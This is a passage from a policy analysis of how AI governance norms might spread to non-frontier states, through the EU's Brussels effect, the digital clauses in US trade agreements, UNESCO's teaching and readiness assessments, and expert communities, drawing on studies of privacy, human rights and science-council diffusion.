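Bradford (2021), in the law review interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, names five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction's rules to spread through its market. The jurisdiction needs a consumer market so large and rich that firms cannot afford to leave it. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to turn market size into rules. It also needs the political will to make those rules strict, which Bradford thinks the United States has mostly lacked since the 1990s. The rules have to govern something that cannot move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which investors can take to another country when financial regulation becomes a burden. Finally, the firm's product or conduct has to be non-divisible, meaning that one version for everybody suits the firm better than a strict version for Europe and a lax one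 elsewhere.

Bradford says the last condition is the most important in the analysis, and it can hold for several reasons. A global merger cannot go ahead in some countries and not in others, so the strictest competition authority in effect decides for all. Separating Europeans' data from everyone else's may be technically difficult. Sometimes a firm could make two versions but would lose economies of scale, or would rather not tell customers outside the EU that they get less protection than customers inside it. Labour standards are the usual contrast, because a company can give its French staff long holidays without giving them to anyone else. EU labour law therefore has little influence of this kind.

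Bradford insists that the EU coerces nobody, because firms adjust out of self-interest. Governments copy EU law for more varied reasons. Exporters that already meet European standards may lobby at home for the same law so that their local competitors bear the same costs, a mechanism that diffusion scholars call competition. But Bradford also points out that EU laws are detailed, available in many languages and suited to countries with small administrations, which can copy them instead of designing their own. A ministry that copies a law to save this work is learning or emulating, and trade may play no part in its decision.

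### Data protection and the adequacy decision

The Brussels effect looks strongest in privacy. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and by March 2025, 172 countries had such laws (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted one over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The faster growth came after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, but it also came after smartphones had reached most of the world, and a common shock like that can be mistaken for EU influence.

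EU privacy law, unlike most EU law, formally rewards countries that meet its standard. Since 1995 the EU has let personal data flow freely only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection, because firms could otherwise escape European law by sending the data abroad. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) describes how a country obtains an adequacy decision. The European Commission examines the country's legislation, rule of law, respect for human rights and how the rules work in practice, and may negotiate changes before publishing a draft decision. A board of the member states' data protection authorities then gives an opinion, representatives of the member states vote, and the commissioners adopt the decision.

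Japan went through this process in two years. In 2014 Greenleaf dismissed Japanese privacy law as an illusion of protection and saw little sign that anyone enforced it. Japan amended the law in 2015, giving individuals more rights and the regulator more powers. Talks with the Commission began in January 2017, and the two sides agreed in principle in July 2018, on the day they signed a large trade agreement. The decision followed in January 2019, and the Commission promised to review it after two years and then every four.

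During the talks, Japan agreed to supplementary rules with the force of law, some of which protect only data that arrives from the EU. For example, information about a person's sexual orientation or trade union membership gets special protection if it came from Europe, but not if a Japanese firm collected it from a Japanese customer. Japan thus applied different rules to European and domestic data, a separation that Bradford's theory treats as difficult. The broader reform, which also covers Japanese citizens, dates from 2015, before the talks opened. Japan may have passed it with an adequacy decision in mind, or it may have wanted the reform anyway.

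Schwartz uses the case to argue that EU power is not purely unilateral. He thinks the threat to block data transfers gave the EU leverage, but that it also bargained, accepted different solutions from different partners, and benefited from a model that foreign legislators found attractive and easy to adopt. The United States got the most flexible treatment. It has no general privacy law, so the EU allowed American companies to certify individually that they followed European principles. The EU's top court struck down that scheme in 2015 and its successor in 2020.

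An EU adequacy decision seems to bring a country more digital trade. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) looked for extra trade after such decisions using a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries should trade given characteristics such as their size and trade agreements. Digital trade was 6 to 14 percent higher, equivalent to a fall in trade costs of up to 9 percent. Countries with adequacy also traded more with each other.

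The American arrangement accounts for most of this result, and Ferracane and colleagues report that the statistically significant estimates depend on it. So the largest measured gain went to a country that had not adopted the norm as general law. For smaller economies, the evidence comes mainly from Argentina and New Zealand, each compared with a weighted blend of similar countries without a decision. Digital trade rose in both, and strongly in Argentina. The trade data end in 2018, so the estimates exclude Japan, Britain and South Korea. Firms in countries without a decision can still gain access by signing contract terms that the Commission has approved, although the paperwork is a heavier burden for small companies.

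Between 2000 and 2021 the EU gave adequacy decisions to fifteen states or territories. More than a hundred of Greenleaf's 172 countries with privacy laws must therefore have neither EU membership nor an adequacy decision. Some may hope for one, as Kenya does, and others may only want to look ready for business with Europe. But adequacy decisions themselves can't have been the direct cause of most of these laws, and how far governments enforce them is a separate problem.

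### Human rights and labour conditions in trade agreements

A trade agreement can make market access explicitly conditional on a norm. Hafner-Burton (2005), in *Trading Human Rights*, studied government repression in 177 states between 1972 and 2002. She distinguished agreements with "hard" human rights standards, under which a violator can lose benefits, from those with "soft" standards, which mention human rights but carry no penalty. Members of agreements with hard standards often became less repressive, while soft standards and human rights treaties made no systematic difference. She calls the mechanism coercion. The result counts somewhat against Simmons's view that treaties without outside enforcement can still change a country from within.

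Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, suspected a selection effect, since a government that expects to keep torturing people has good reason to avoid an agreement that will punish it. When they used matching, which compares members with non-members that looked similar beforehand, the benefit of hard standards disappeared. Matching only accounts for measured differences, so this does not prove that conditions never work, but it does make the original finding weak evidence that conditions changed anyone's mind.

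Trade may also spread standards without a clause requiring them. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash 2009) covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. A country's overall openness to trade mattered less than which countries it exported to. Countries whose export customers had strong legal protection for unions and collective bargaining tended to have stricter labour laws themselves. The link was weaker for labour practices than for labour laws, so some of these governments probably changed their laws without changing much in practice.

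In that study, norms spread from importers to exporters, because exporters want to keep their customers. Non-frontier states mostly import AI models. If the labour pattern held for AI, it would push American and Chinese rules towards those of their customers, and would have little effect on the rules of a country that sells no AI abroad. The exceptions would be countries whose firms sell software, outsourced services or AI-equipped machinery to Europe, such as India or Vietnam.

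### Which governments have copied the AI Act

European politicians expected the AI Act to repeat the success of the GDPR. Anda Bologa, in an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that few other countries were following it. Peru had passed two laws modelled on the EU's, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Australia, Japan, Singapore and others had chosen lighter approaches. She reports several explanations from legal scholars. The Act combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute, which makes it hard for other countries to copy. The EU also acted before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had finished their own work. While nearly every government agrees that privacy deserves protection, many expect more good than harm from AI.

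That description was fair in 2025 but is now out of date. Canada's bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Kazakhstan enacted an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the following month. Both laws sort AI systems by risk and prohibit some uses, as the EU does. South Korea's framework act, passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026, and Peru issued its detailed decree in September 2025. Brazil's bill also sorts systems by risk, though industry lobbying has weakened some of its provisions. It passed the Senate in late 2024 but was still not law at the end of July 2026. Chile's bill, which closely follows the AI Act, has stalled.

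Korea's AI law differs a lot from its EU model. According to CEPA, it uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but leaves out most of the EU's inspections before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the ministry, and outside certification is voluntary. Fines stop at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas EU fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Korean law also provides tax breaks and research money for domestic AI firms. The fine would hardly affect a large developer, although the developer might well care about its relations with the ministry.

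Governments have copied the EU AI Act's categories more readily than its obligations. They have copied its rules for frontier models least, although these matter most for an AI safety norm. Schwab and colleagues found at most one binding requirement outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models.

One reason may be that the AI Act offers nothing like an adequacy decision. A government that copies the GDPR may eventually win free data flows for its firms, but if it copies the AI Act, its exporters must still meet the EU's requirements separately. The Act does provide for testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU, but this is a much smaller benefit. The copying that has happened is therefore more likely to reflect learning or emulation, and perhaps more likely to leave out expensive provisions.

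### Firms that cite the Act

Companies might spread EU rules even where governments do not. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47 percent of the firms citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the foundation's conclusion that a Brussels effect is visible, though not yet broad.

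Only 13 percent of the companies, about 390, had any formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53 percent, or roughly 205, cited the Act, and 47 percent of that group were outside the EU. That is about 96 firms, or around 3 percent of the whole sample. Just under 40 percent of the 96 are in North America, about 28 percent in Asia and 24 percent in European countries outside the EU, which leaves about eight companies in all other regions together. If the de jure effect depends on exporters who already follow EU rules lobbying at home, most non-frontier states have hardly any companies to do the lobbying.

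The survey also cannot separate the Brussels effect from ordinary compliance. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU, which includes American firms with European customers. A de facto effect in Bradford's sense would mean that such a firm also follows the Act's rules for customers in Peru or Thailand, and we cannot tell this from a sentence in an annual report. Firms outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU firms on measures such as board oversight and having an AI strategy. But only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

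### Can developers divide a model?

For frontier models, the de facto effect depends on whether a developer can comply in Europe and do less elsewhere, and there is a good case that it can. Much of what the AI Act requires from model providers is documentation: technical files for regulators, information for firms that build on the model, and a summary of the training material. A developer can write these for Europe without providing them in countries such as Indonesia. It can also set different content filters by country, since filters are often software separate from the model. Or it can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its Llama models that process images, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. Bradford's first condition also does not hold for a company willing to forgo the EU market for a while.

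Supporters of this view reply that the safety duties attach to the model itself. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. In its chapter on the most capable models, signatories agree to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards if the risk is too high and protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run it) from theft. A company tests a model once and then sells the same model in many countries. If the developer protects every copy of the weights, they are safe from theft everywhere. Training a second model with fewer precautions for the rest of the world would cost far more than it saved. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the code to keep their access to Europe.

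The reply seems right for testing and security, but weaker for safeguards. Given the language gap that Singapore's testers found, a model could satisfy European evaluators and still be easy to misuse in Thai. Developers had also published safety frameworks before the code existed, so some of the testing would have happened without the EU's rules. Even a complete de facto effect would give a government outside the EU a safer product but no authority over it. The test reports and incident notices go to the EU's AI Office. If the EU relaxed its rules, or a developer lost interest in Europe, a country that had relied on the spillover would have no body of its own to take over.

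### The digital clauses in American trade agreements

Market access can also discourage regulation. Since 2025 the United States has negotiated a series of Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which partners accept American demands in return for a lower tariff than they would otherwise face. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from a trade association of technology companies, lists ten agreements concluded by August 2026, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten partners are non-frontier by the compute test, and each agreement includes a promise not to discriminate against American digital products or services.

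The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, signed on 26 October 2025, is a typical example. Malaysia must not take "measures that discriminate against" American digital services or American products delivered digitally. A footnote adds that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest". Malaysia must also consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

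*Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, a March 2026 post on a trade law blog, sets out the equivalent clauses in nine of the agreements, and their wording varies more than one would expect.

| Partner | Promise not to discriminate covers | Digital trade agreements with other countries | Entry into force after both sides notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Digital services and products, with the right-to-regulate footnote | Must consult the US first if essential US interests are at stake | 60 days |
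| Cambodia | Digital services and products | Same as Malaysia | Same day |
| Indonesia | Digital services and products | Must "communicate with" the US first | 90 days |
| Bangladesh | Digital products only | US may end the agreement and restore tariffs if consultations fail | 60 days |
| Guatemala | Digital services and products | US may end the agreement and restore tariffs | 30 days |
| Taiwan | Digital services and products | Same as Guatemala, for a list of countries in US law that includes China | Next day |
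| Argentina | Digital services and products | No clause | 60 days |
| Ecuador | Digital services and products | No clause | 30 days |
| El Salvador | Digital services and products | No clause | 5 days |

Whether these promises limit AI rules depends on what counts as discrimination, which the agreements do not define. Suppose Malaysia copied the EU's testing duties for the largest models. The rule would name no country, but nearly all the companies it covered would be American or Chinese. It would be safe if discrimination requires intent, but the United States could object if an uneven effect is enough. The blog post leaves this question open. It also gives Malaysia's footnote little weight, although a government in a dispute would surely rather have it than not. Bangladesh's clause leaves out digital services, so it may not cover an online chatbot.

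Another provision, which bears more directly on AI oversight, bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over or give access to "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, describes a similar clause in Indonesia's agreement. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns against such deals, argues in *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* that the Indonesian clause prohibits regulators and independent experts from reviewing algorithms as a condition of market access, and so makes citizens less safe.

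The Malaysian text allows more oversight than that criticism suggests. A regulator may demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided it guards against leaks. The provision does not apply to government procurement, so Malaysia could copy Japan's checks on AI suppliers. It apparently rules out a general licensing system in which every developer must open its code before selling. It is unclear whether a regulator could demand model weights, which are arguably "proprietary knowledge" but hardly source code, because the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms. Testing a model through its ordinary interface, as most outside evaluators do, would require neither weights nor source code.

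For AI inside physical goods, such as cars or medical devices, a different article may matter more. It requires Malaysia to admit American goods that meet US or international standards without extra conformity assessment. A Malaysian rule requiring its own safety test for the AI in an imported American machine could directly conflict with this obligation.

### What the clauses have prevented so far

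By the end of 2026 there was no public case of a government dropping an AI rule because of one of these agreements. According to the March blog post, the legal questions were hypothetical because nobody had litigated them, and the effect on domestic policy was unclear. An effect could easily go unnoticed, because officials who cut a paragraph from a draft to avoid trouble with Washington seldom announce it. Researchers would need successive drafts, or the American comments on them, to detect it. Public Citizen says that the United States has already used similar provisions against other countries' digital taxes, competition cases and online safety laws, which makes a similar complaint about AI plausible.

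Many of the promises may not yet be binding, because each agreement enters into force only after both sides finish their domestic procedures and notify each other. In mid-July, The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it. Thailand and the United States announced in November that they had substantially concluded an agreement, but they had not signed it or published its terms, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026). The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) described Vietnam as still negotiating at the end of November.

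Malaysian officials have a reason to respect the digital clauses whether or not parliament ratifies the agreement. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the original threats, but the American government has since turned to trade investigations under another law. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reported that the office would consider up to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Those commitments include the digital clauses.

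They also have a reason to doubt the bargain. Malaysia signed on the understanding that its tariff would be 19 percent. A 10 percent tariff concerning forced labour has applied since July, and Johari said the total could reach 28 percent, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). The agreement gives Malaysia little protection against this, because it allows either side to impose additional tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect its economic or national security. DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, a law firm update, notes that Indonesia's agreement also places far more obligations on Indonesia than on the United States.

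The forced-labour tariff is itself a trade condition that promotes a norm. The agreement requires Malaysia to ban imports made with forced labour within two years of the agreement taking effect, and Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, reported that the country's relatively low rate depended on promised reforms. If Malaysia passes the ban and the tariff rises anyway, other governments will have less reason to change their laws in exchange for market access, whether the condition concerns forced labour or AI.

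## The view that international organisations spread norms by teaching

Some political scientists think teaching by international organisations can persuade states to create institutions for which there was no demand at home. Trade conditions give governments a material reason to change their laws, while UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, can offer almost no material incentives. Its staff can tell governments which institutions a modern state ought to have, help draft the laws that create them, and introduce officials to colleagues from countries that already have them.

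### UNESCO and the science councils

In the decades after the Second World War, governments in rich and poor countries created public bodies to coordinate scientific research. In *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore (1993) found that states' circumstances, such as their number of scientists, research spending, income per head and military spending, did not predict which states created these bodies and when. This counts against the usual explanation, which was that a country creates such a body once it has enough scientists, industry or military rivals to need one and groups at home press for it.

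The Congo created its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research jobs and spent 0.11 percent of its gross domestic product on research. Cameroon, with eighty scientists, created its own in 1965. Both spent a little over 2 percent of national income on defence, so military competition doesn't explain the councils well either.

Finnemore argued instead that UNESCO had taught states to want such a body. In the early 1950s UNESCO surveyed its members' existing research councils. In the 1960s it held regional conferences on science policy and sent missions to help set up new bodies in fifteen countries, including Ethiopia, Iran, Kenya, Senegal and Venezuela. Some governments drafted the founding law themselves, but nearly all of those drafts cited a UNESCO conference.

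UNESCO helped write the law that set up Lebanon's research council. In 1961 a UNESCO official, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed a council with an elaborate three-tier structure, which his superiors made him simplify. A Lebanese commission wrote its own draft that November, and in February 1962 UNESCO combined the two. De Hemptinne's version guaranteed the council at least 1 percent of the state budget. By spring 1964 the council existed, and a senior British science official was advising it as a UNESCO consultant.

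Finnemore worked in UNESCO's archives and acknowledges that this could bias the account in UNESCO's favour. Files in Beirut or Yaoundé might show that ministers had wanted a council for years. Decolonisation is another possible explanation, since the Congo and Cameroon both became independent in 1960 and were setting up most of their institutions at once. But that does not explain why a new state with nine scientists would want a science council, unless someone had suggested that states should have one. This looks more like emulation than learning, in the terms of diffusion research, because there was little evidence that a council helped countries with so little science. The study explains only why the councils were created, not what they achieved, and a council with nine scientists to coordinate may not have done much.

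### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

Researchers can test this view more precisely on human rights, because they can compare each feature the United Nations recommended with what governments built. A national human rights institution is an independent public agency that monitors how the state treats people, advises on legislation and, in most countries, takes complaints. About twenty countries had one before 1990, and more than a hundred had one by 2016. The UN's standard for them, the Paris Principles, is a non-binding General Assembly resolution.

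*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) records which of 22 design features national human rights institutions in 107 countries had when governments founded them. The Paris Principles firmly prescribe eight of these features, mostly with the word "shall". For example, a constitution or statute must establish the institution. Nine others, such as the power to hear individual complaints, have flexible wording that is vague, optional or conditional. The Principles do not mention the remaining five, such as a rule against dismissing the institution's leaders without cause.

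The wording of an international agreement is usually poor evidence of its influence on governments. Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorruption Agencies* (2015) explains that governments may choose firm words for duties they already expect to meet, or for duties where they most fear that others will cheat. The Paris Principles largely avoid this problem because governments had little part in writing them. Fifty people from 35 countries, many of them from existing human rights institutions, NGOs and UN agencies, met in Paris for three days in 1991. Four of them wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1993, unchanged and without a vote. The drafters knew so little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen that they left out or played down several typical features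 of those offices. Linos and Pegram later surveyed experts, who rated the firmly and flexibly worded features as equally hard to implement.

The table gives the estimated probability that a new institution had a feature of each kind.

| Wording in the Paris Principles | Democracies, before Paris | Democracies, after | Authoritarian states, before Paris | Authoritarian states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
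| Firm | 65% | 76% | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible | 65% | 64% | 64% | 44% |

Democracies added firmly worded features and kept about as many flexibly worded ones. Authoritarian governments added even more of the firmly worded ones, but included far fewer of the flexibly worded ones than their predecessors had. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments wanted to appear to meet the international standard without creating a strong watchdog. According to the abstract of a companion article, in International Law Reporter's *Architects of Their Own Making* (2016), institutions founded after the UN's endorsement had as many safeguards as earlier ones. So the Principles helped to spread the institutions and changed their design, but apparently did not make the average one stronger.

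Linos and Pegram call the comparison over time tentative. It covers different countries before and after 1991, and only thirty authoritarian states in total. Comparing the features of institutions founded after the meeting gives stronger evidence. Authoritarian states had an 81 percent chance of adopting a firmly worded feature and a 42 percent chance of adopting an unmentioned one. Flexibly worded features were no more likely to be adopted than unmentioned ones.

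Chile's debate over the national human rights institution it founded in 2009 illustrates the problem with flexible wording. The law included several firmly worded features that were rare in Latin America, such as seats for civil society, but it did not let the institution receive individual complaints. A minister, Antonio Viera-Gallo, defended the omission by pointing out that the Paris Principles did not treat this power as indispensable. The regional representative of the UN's human rights chief objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it, and so had to argue for more than the UN's own standard required.

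Pressure from richer countries may explain part of the pattern. According to *The design of national human rights institutions*, countries that receive more American aid or are under EU membership conditions are more likely to have strong institutions. That could explain why some countries have stronger institutions than others. It does not easily explain why the same government would adopt the features marked "shall" and leave out those marked "may", unless donors were using the Principles as a checklist. In that case, the Principles would have determined which features governments adopted, and donors would have added some of the pressure to adopt them.

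### Safeguards that went with effective institutions

A government can copy an institution's design without the institution achieving anything. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram 2017) therefore studied effectiveness, and found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to it, even in authoritarian and transitional regimes. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. The Paris Principles made this power optional, and Chile left it out. Part of the evidence comes from expert opinion. In the 2016 study, 36 specialists rated institutions with more safeguards as more effective, but they may have based their ratings partly on the institutions' legal powers.

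Linos and Pegram suspect that firm wording also worked because someone was checking compliance. A committee of peers grades each institution against the Principles, and an "A" brings speaking rights in the UN Human Rights Council. Linos and Pegram know of no foreign aid or loan that depended directly on the grade, but campaigners can easily use a single letter. The committee has downgraded institutions in Honduras, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Venezuela, but it can also be lenient. Qatar's institution kept its "A" in 2016, although the campaign group Alkarama complained that it was not independent of the executive.

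The main lesson for drafters of soft law on AI is to put the essential institutional features in firm language. Campaigners can check whether a state has complied with a sentence such as "the authority shall be able to obtain test results from any provider". If the text only encourages states to promote cooperation with providers, campaigners have nothing to check, and a reluctant minister can cite it as proof that the stronger power is optional. The AI convention's requirement of testing "where appropriate" has the same weakness, although the convention will be binding.

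Firm language has drawbacks. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created human rights institutions sooner under a looser text. Firm language also spreads the drafters' mistakes, and some of those drafters had only three days and knew little about Latin America. Flexible language can work, as the tobacco treaty's optional picture warnings showed. Wording probably matters most where the government would rather not act. Health ministries mostly wanted the picture warnings, whereas few authoritarian governments want a strong human rights watchdog.

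### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. It is not binding, and some of its wording is loose. Under one provision on open data, which UNESCO (2025) quotes in a submission to a UN panel, states "should consider reviewing their policies and regulatory frameworks". Under another, they should encourage companies to give scientists access to data. Both would count as flexible under Linos and Pegram's coding, and a government could do almost nothing and still say it had complied.

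Very little of the Recommendation concerns severe risks from advanced models. Its principles include safety and security, but most of its policy advice is about broader ethical issues, including gender, the environment, culture, education and work. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the tool for putting the Recommendation into practice, has the same emphasis. Its questionnaire has 22 categories, and none of their headings refers to dangerous capabilities, the testing of general-purpose models or the reporting of serious incidents. The closest items are a category on online safety and a question about whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before AI is used in certain fields. UNESCO's separate ethical impact assessment for individual systems is nearer to a safety test.

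The Recommendation could still help indirectly with severe risks. A country that creates an AI office to deal with biased welfare algorithms could later have that office collect incident reports. This only works if the country sets up the office and gives it staff and money, so the assessments matter mostly because of the institutions they lead to.

### How a readiness assessment works

The Recommendation required UNESCO to develop a method to help interested states assess how prepared they were to carry it out. UNESCO's staff wrote the method with more than twenty experts and launched it in December 2022. States choose whether to take part, but outside donors pay for much of the work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, a total of 57 if no country appears twice. This dependence on donors matters more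 now that the United States is leaving UNESCO.

An independent consultant or research organisation then does the assessment. In Chile, UNESCO hired the local consultancy Foresight, according to indicelatam.cl. In Ukraine, it is working with PMCG, the consultancy behind *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. A national team with members from government, universities, civil society, business and UNESCO supports the consultant.

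The questions cover five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Some are about statistics, such as research spending. Others are about what the government has done, and a few of these come close to testing whether an institution exists in practice. UNESCO asks whether a dedicated body leads the national AI strategy, whether the strategy allocates a budget, whether anyone has assessed its results, and which ministry is responsible. The manual also requires the team to distinguish between a lack of money, a lack of skills and political obstacles, because each needs a different response.

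The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap of recommended changes, which UNESCO uses to decide what help to offer. UNESCO publishes the findings online but does not rank countries. In late 2025 it said that over 70 countries were carrying out an assessment or had finished one. Others have started since, such as Kazakhstan in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

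Many of the findings UNESCO reports are about development. In Indonesia, research spending was 0.2 percent of gross domestic product, and in Senegal fewer than 30 percent of science and engineering students were women. Kenya's assessment found that 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in towns. UNESCO picked these examples for a panel on science and innovation, so they are weak evidence of what the full reports emphasise. But a finance minister who reads them will probably conclude that broadband is more urgent than AI inspection.

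### What followed in Chile, El Salvador and India

Chile was the first country to finish and publish an assessment, in four phases over less than a year. The report identified poor coordination between ministries over data and large gaps in how the public sector governs technology. Chile's stalled AI bill draws largely on the EU AI Act, so UNESCO's influence is more likely to have been on the decision to legislate than on the bill's content. Schwab and colleagues found no AI-specific body with enforcement powers in Chile.

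In El Salvador, by contrast, the National Artificial Intelligence Agency existed before UNESCO's assessment, so the assessment cannot have led to its creation. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that UNESCO prepared the assessment with the agency, and that it praised the country's existing laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The assessment may still have given the agency a plan, or an argument for more money.

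India's report came out at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. According to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), UNESCO developed it with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, and the McGovern Foundation supported it. Here too the main public body existed before the assessment, and less than a year is too short for laws or budgets to show whether the report had an effect.

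Kazakhstan enacted its AI law six months before it began its assessment. South Africa had its assessment by 2025 but still withdrew its draft AI policy the following year. None of these cases proves that the assessments fail, but the governments of El Salvador, India and Kazakhstan were already active on AI, so the selection effect applies here too. Cambodia will be more informative. According to a policy database's entry for OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), the country has no finalised AI strategy and responsibility is split between institutions. If Cambodia gets a lead body with a budget in the next few years, and the founding documents cite the roadmap as the laws of the 1960s cited UNESCO's conferences, that will be fairly good evidence of teaching.

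### The UN Development Programme's assessments

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs similar assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 "landscape assessments" completed between 2024 and 2026, and reports that ten more are under way. Like UNESCO, UNDP works where governments ask for help, though its own priorities in each country also affect the choice. It does not rank countries either, and it warns that the 26 are not a representative sample.

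UNESCO measures a country against a text that its government has approved, while UNDP starts from how AI is already entering the country. UNDP mainly argues that AI arrives through purchasing, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure choices, often before a strategy exists, so an assessment should identify which dependencies and missing skills are causing trouble now. This suits states without frontier AI developers, since they can attach safety conditions to what they buy. But UNDP's approach has no agreed standard, so it is harder to judge afterwards whether a country has fallen short.

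The two programmes also overlap. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) takes UNESCO's Recommendation as its framework. Sharing the work avoids sending two teams to the same ministry, but makes it harder to credit either organisation with what Bangladesh does next.

### Reports instead of reforms

Governments have reasons to welcome an assessment even if they plan no reforms. A donor often pays, nobody publishes a ranking of countries, and the launch gives a minister an event with the United Nations. Governments can also point to the finished report when asked what they are doing about AI. The index by Adams and colleagues shows this tendency, with workshops far more common than oversight bodies.

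UNESCO replies that the report is a first step. It says that readiness changes over time, and that assessments give governments evidence for investing in particular areas and help UNESCO tailor its support to the gaps they find. The latest round of McGovern funding includes money for follow-up work and a synthesis of completed assessments. UNESCO believes that ranking countries would hinder an honest exchange. UNDP similarly presents its assessments as a diagnosis for countries where AI is already in use.

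This is a reasonable answer for governments that want to act but lack the staff to plan it, and a much weaker one for governments that would rather not act. The Paris Principles had the most effect on reluctant governments when the wording was firm and a committee gave out grades, and UNESCO's assessments have neither. Public grades might drive some countries away, but UNESCO could check its results without ranking anyone. The questionnaire already asks about laws, a lead body and a budget, so governments could answer those questions again two years after each report, and UNESCO could publish both sets of answers together.

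## The view that expert communities and researcher exchanges spread norms

Some political scientists think norms take hold better when the people who believe in them stay on as government officials, unlike UNESCO's consultants, who assess a country, write a report and leave. On this view, a government facing a problem it doesn't understand asks experts for advice and ends up employing some of them. The experts then change policy from inside the ministry and stay in contact with colleagues abroad who think about the problem in the same way.

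The political scientist Peter Haas developed this argument in a 1989 study of pollution in the Mediterranean and generalised it in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). The 1992 paper defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Marine biologists who all wanted a clean sea but disagreed about whether sewage or oil was killing the fish would not be an epistemic community, because they would not share beliefs about the cause.

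The process starts when a government is uncertain what its own choices will lead to, or when its success may depend on what other governments choose. Haas stresses that the government then needs an explanation of how a physical or social process works, such as what industrial gases do to the ozone layer, more than it needs raw data. Experts supply the explanation, and with it a view of where the country's interests lie. If they gain posts in ministries and in the secretariats of international organisations, their view becomes part of how those offices work. Haas thinks cooperation can then continue even after the powerful states that first backed it can no longer compel others to cooperate.

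Haas also argues that experts can shape the form a policy takes, but that how far states follow their advice still depends heavily on who holds power. In the same collection, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights.

### Scientists in Mediterranean ministries

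In 1975 the governments around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan against pollution, organised by the UN Environment Programme. Several of the poorer governments suspected that pollution control would hold back their industry, and Algeria was openly hostile at first. The UN programme gave laboratories in these countries equipment and training, which put local marine scientists in a position to advise ministers.

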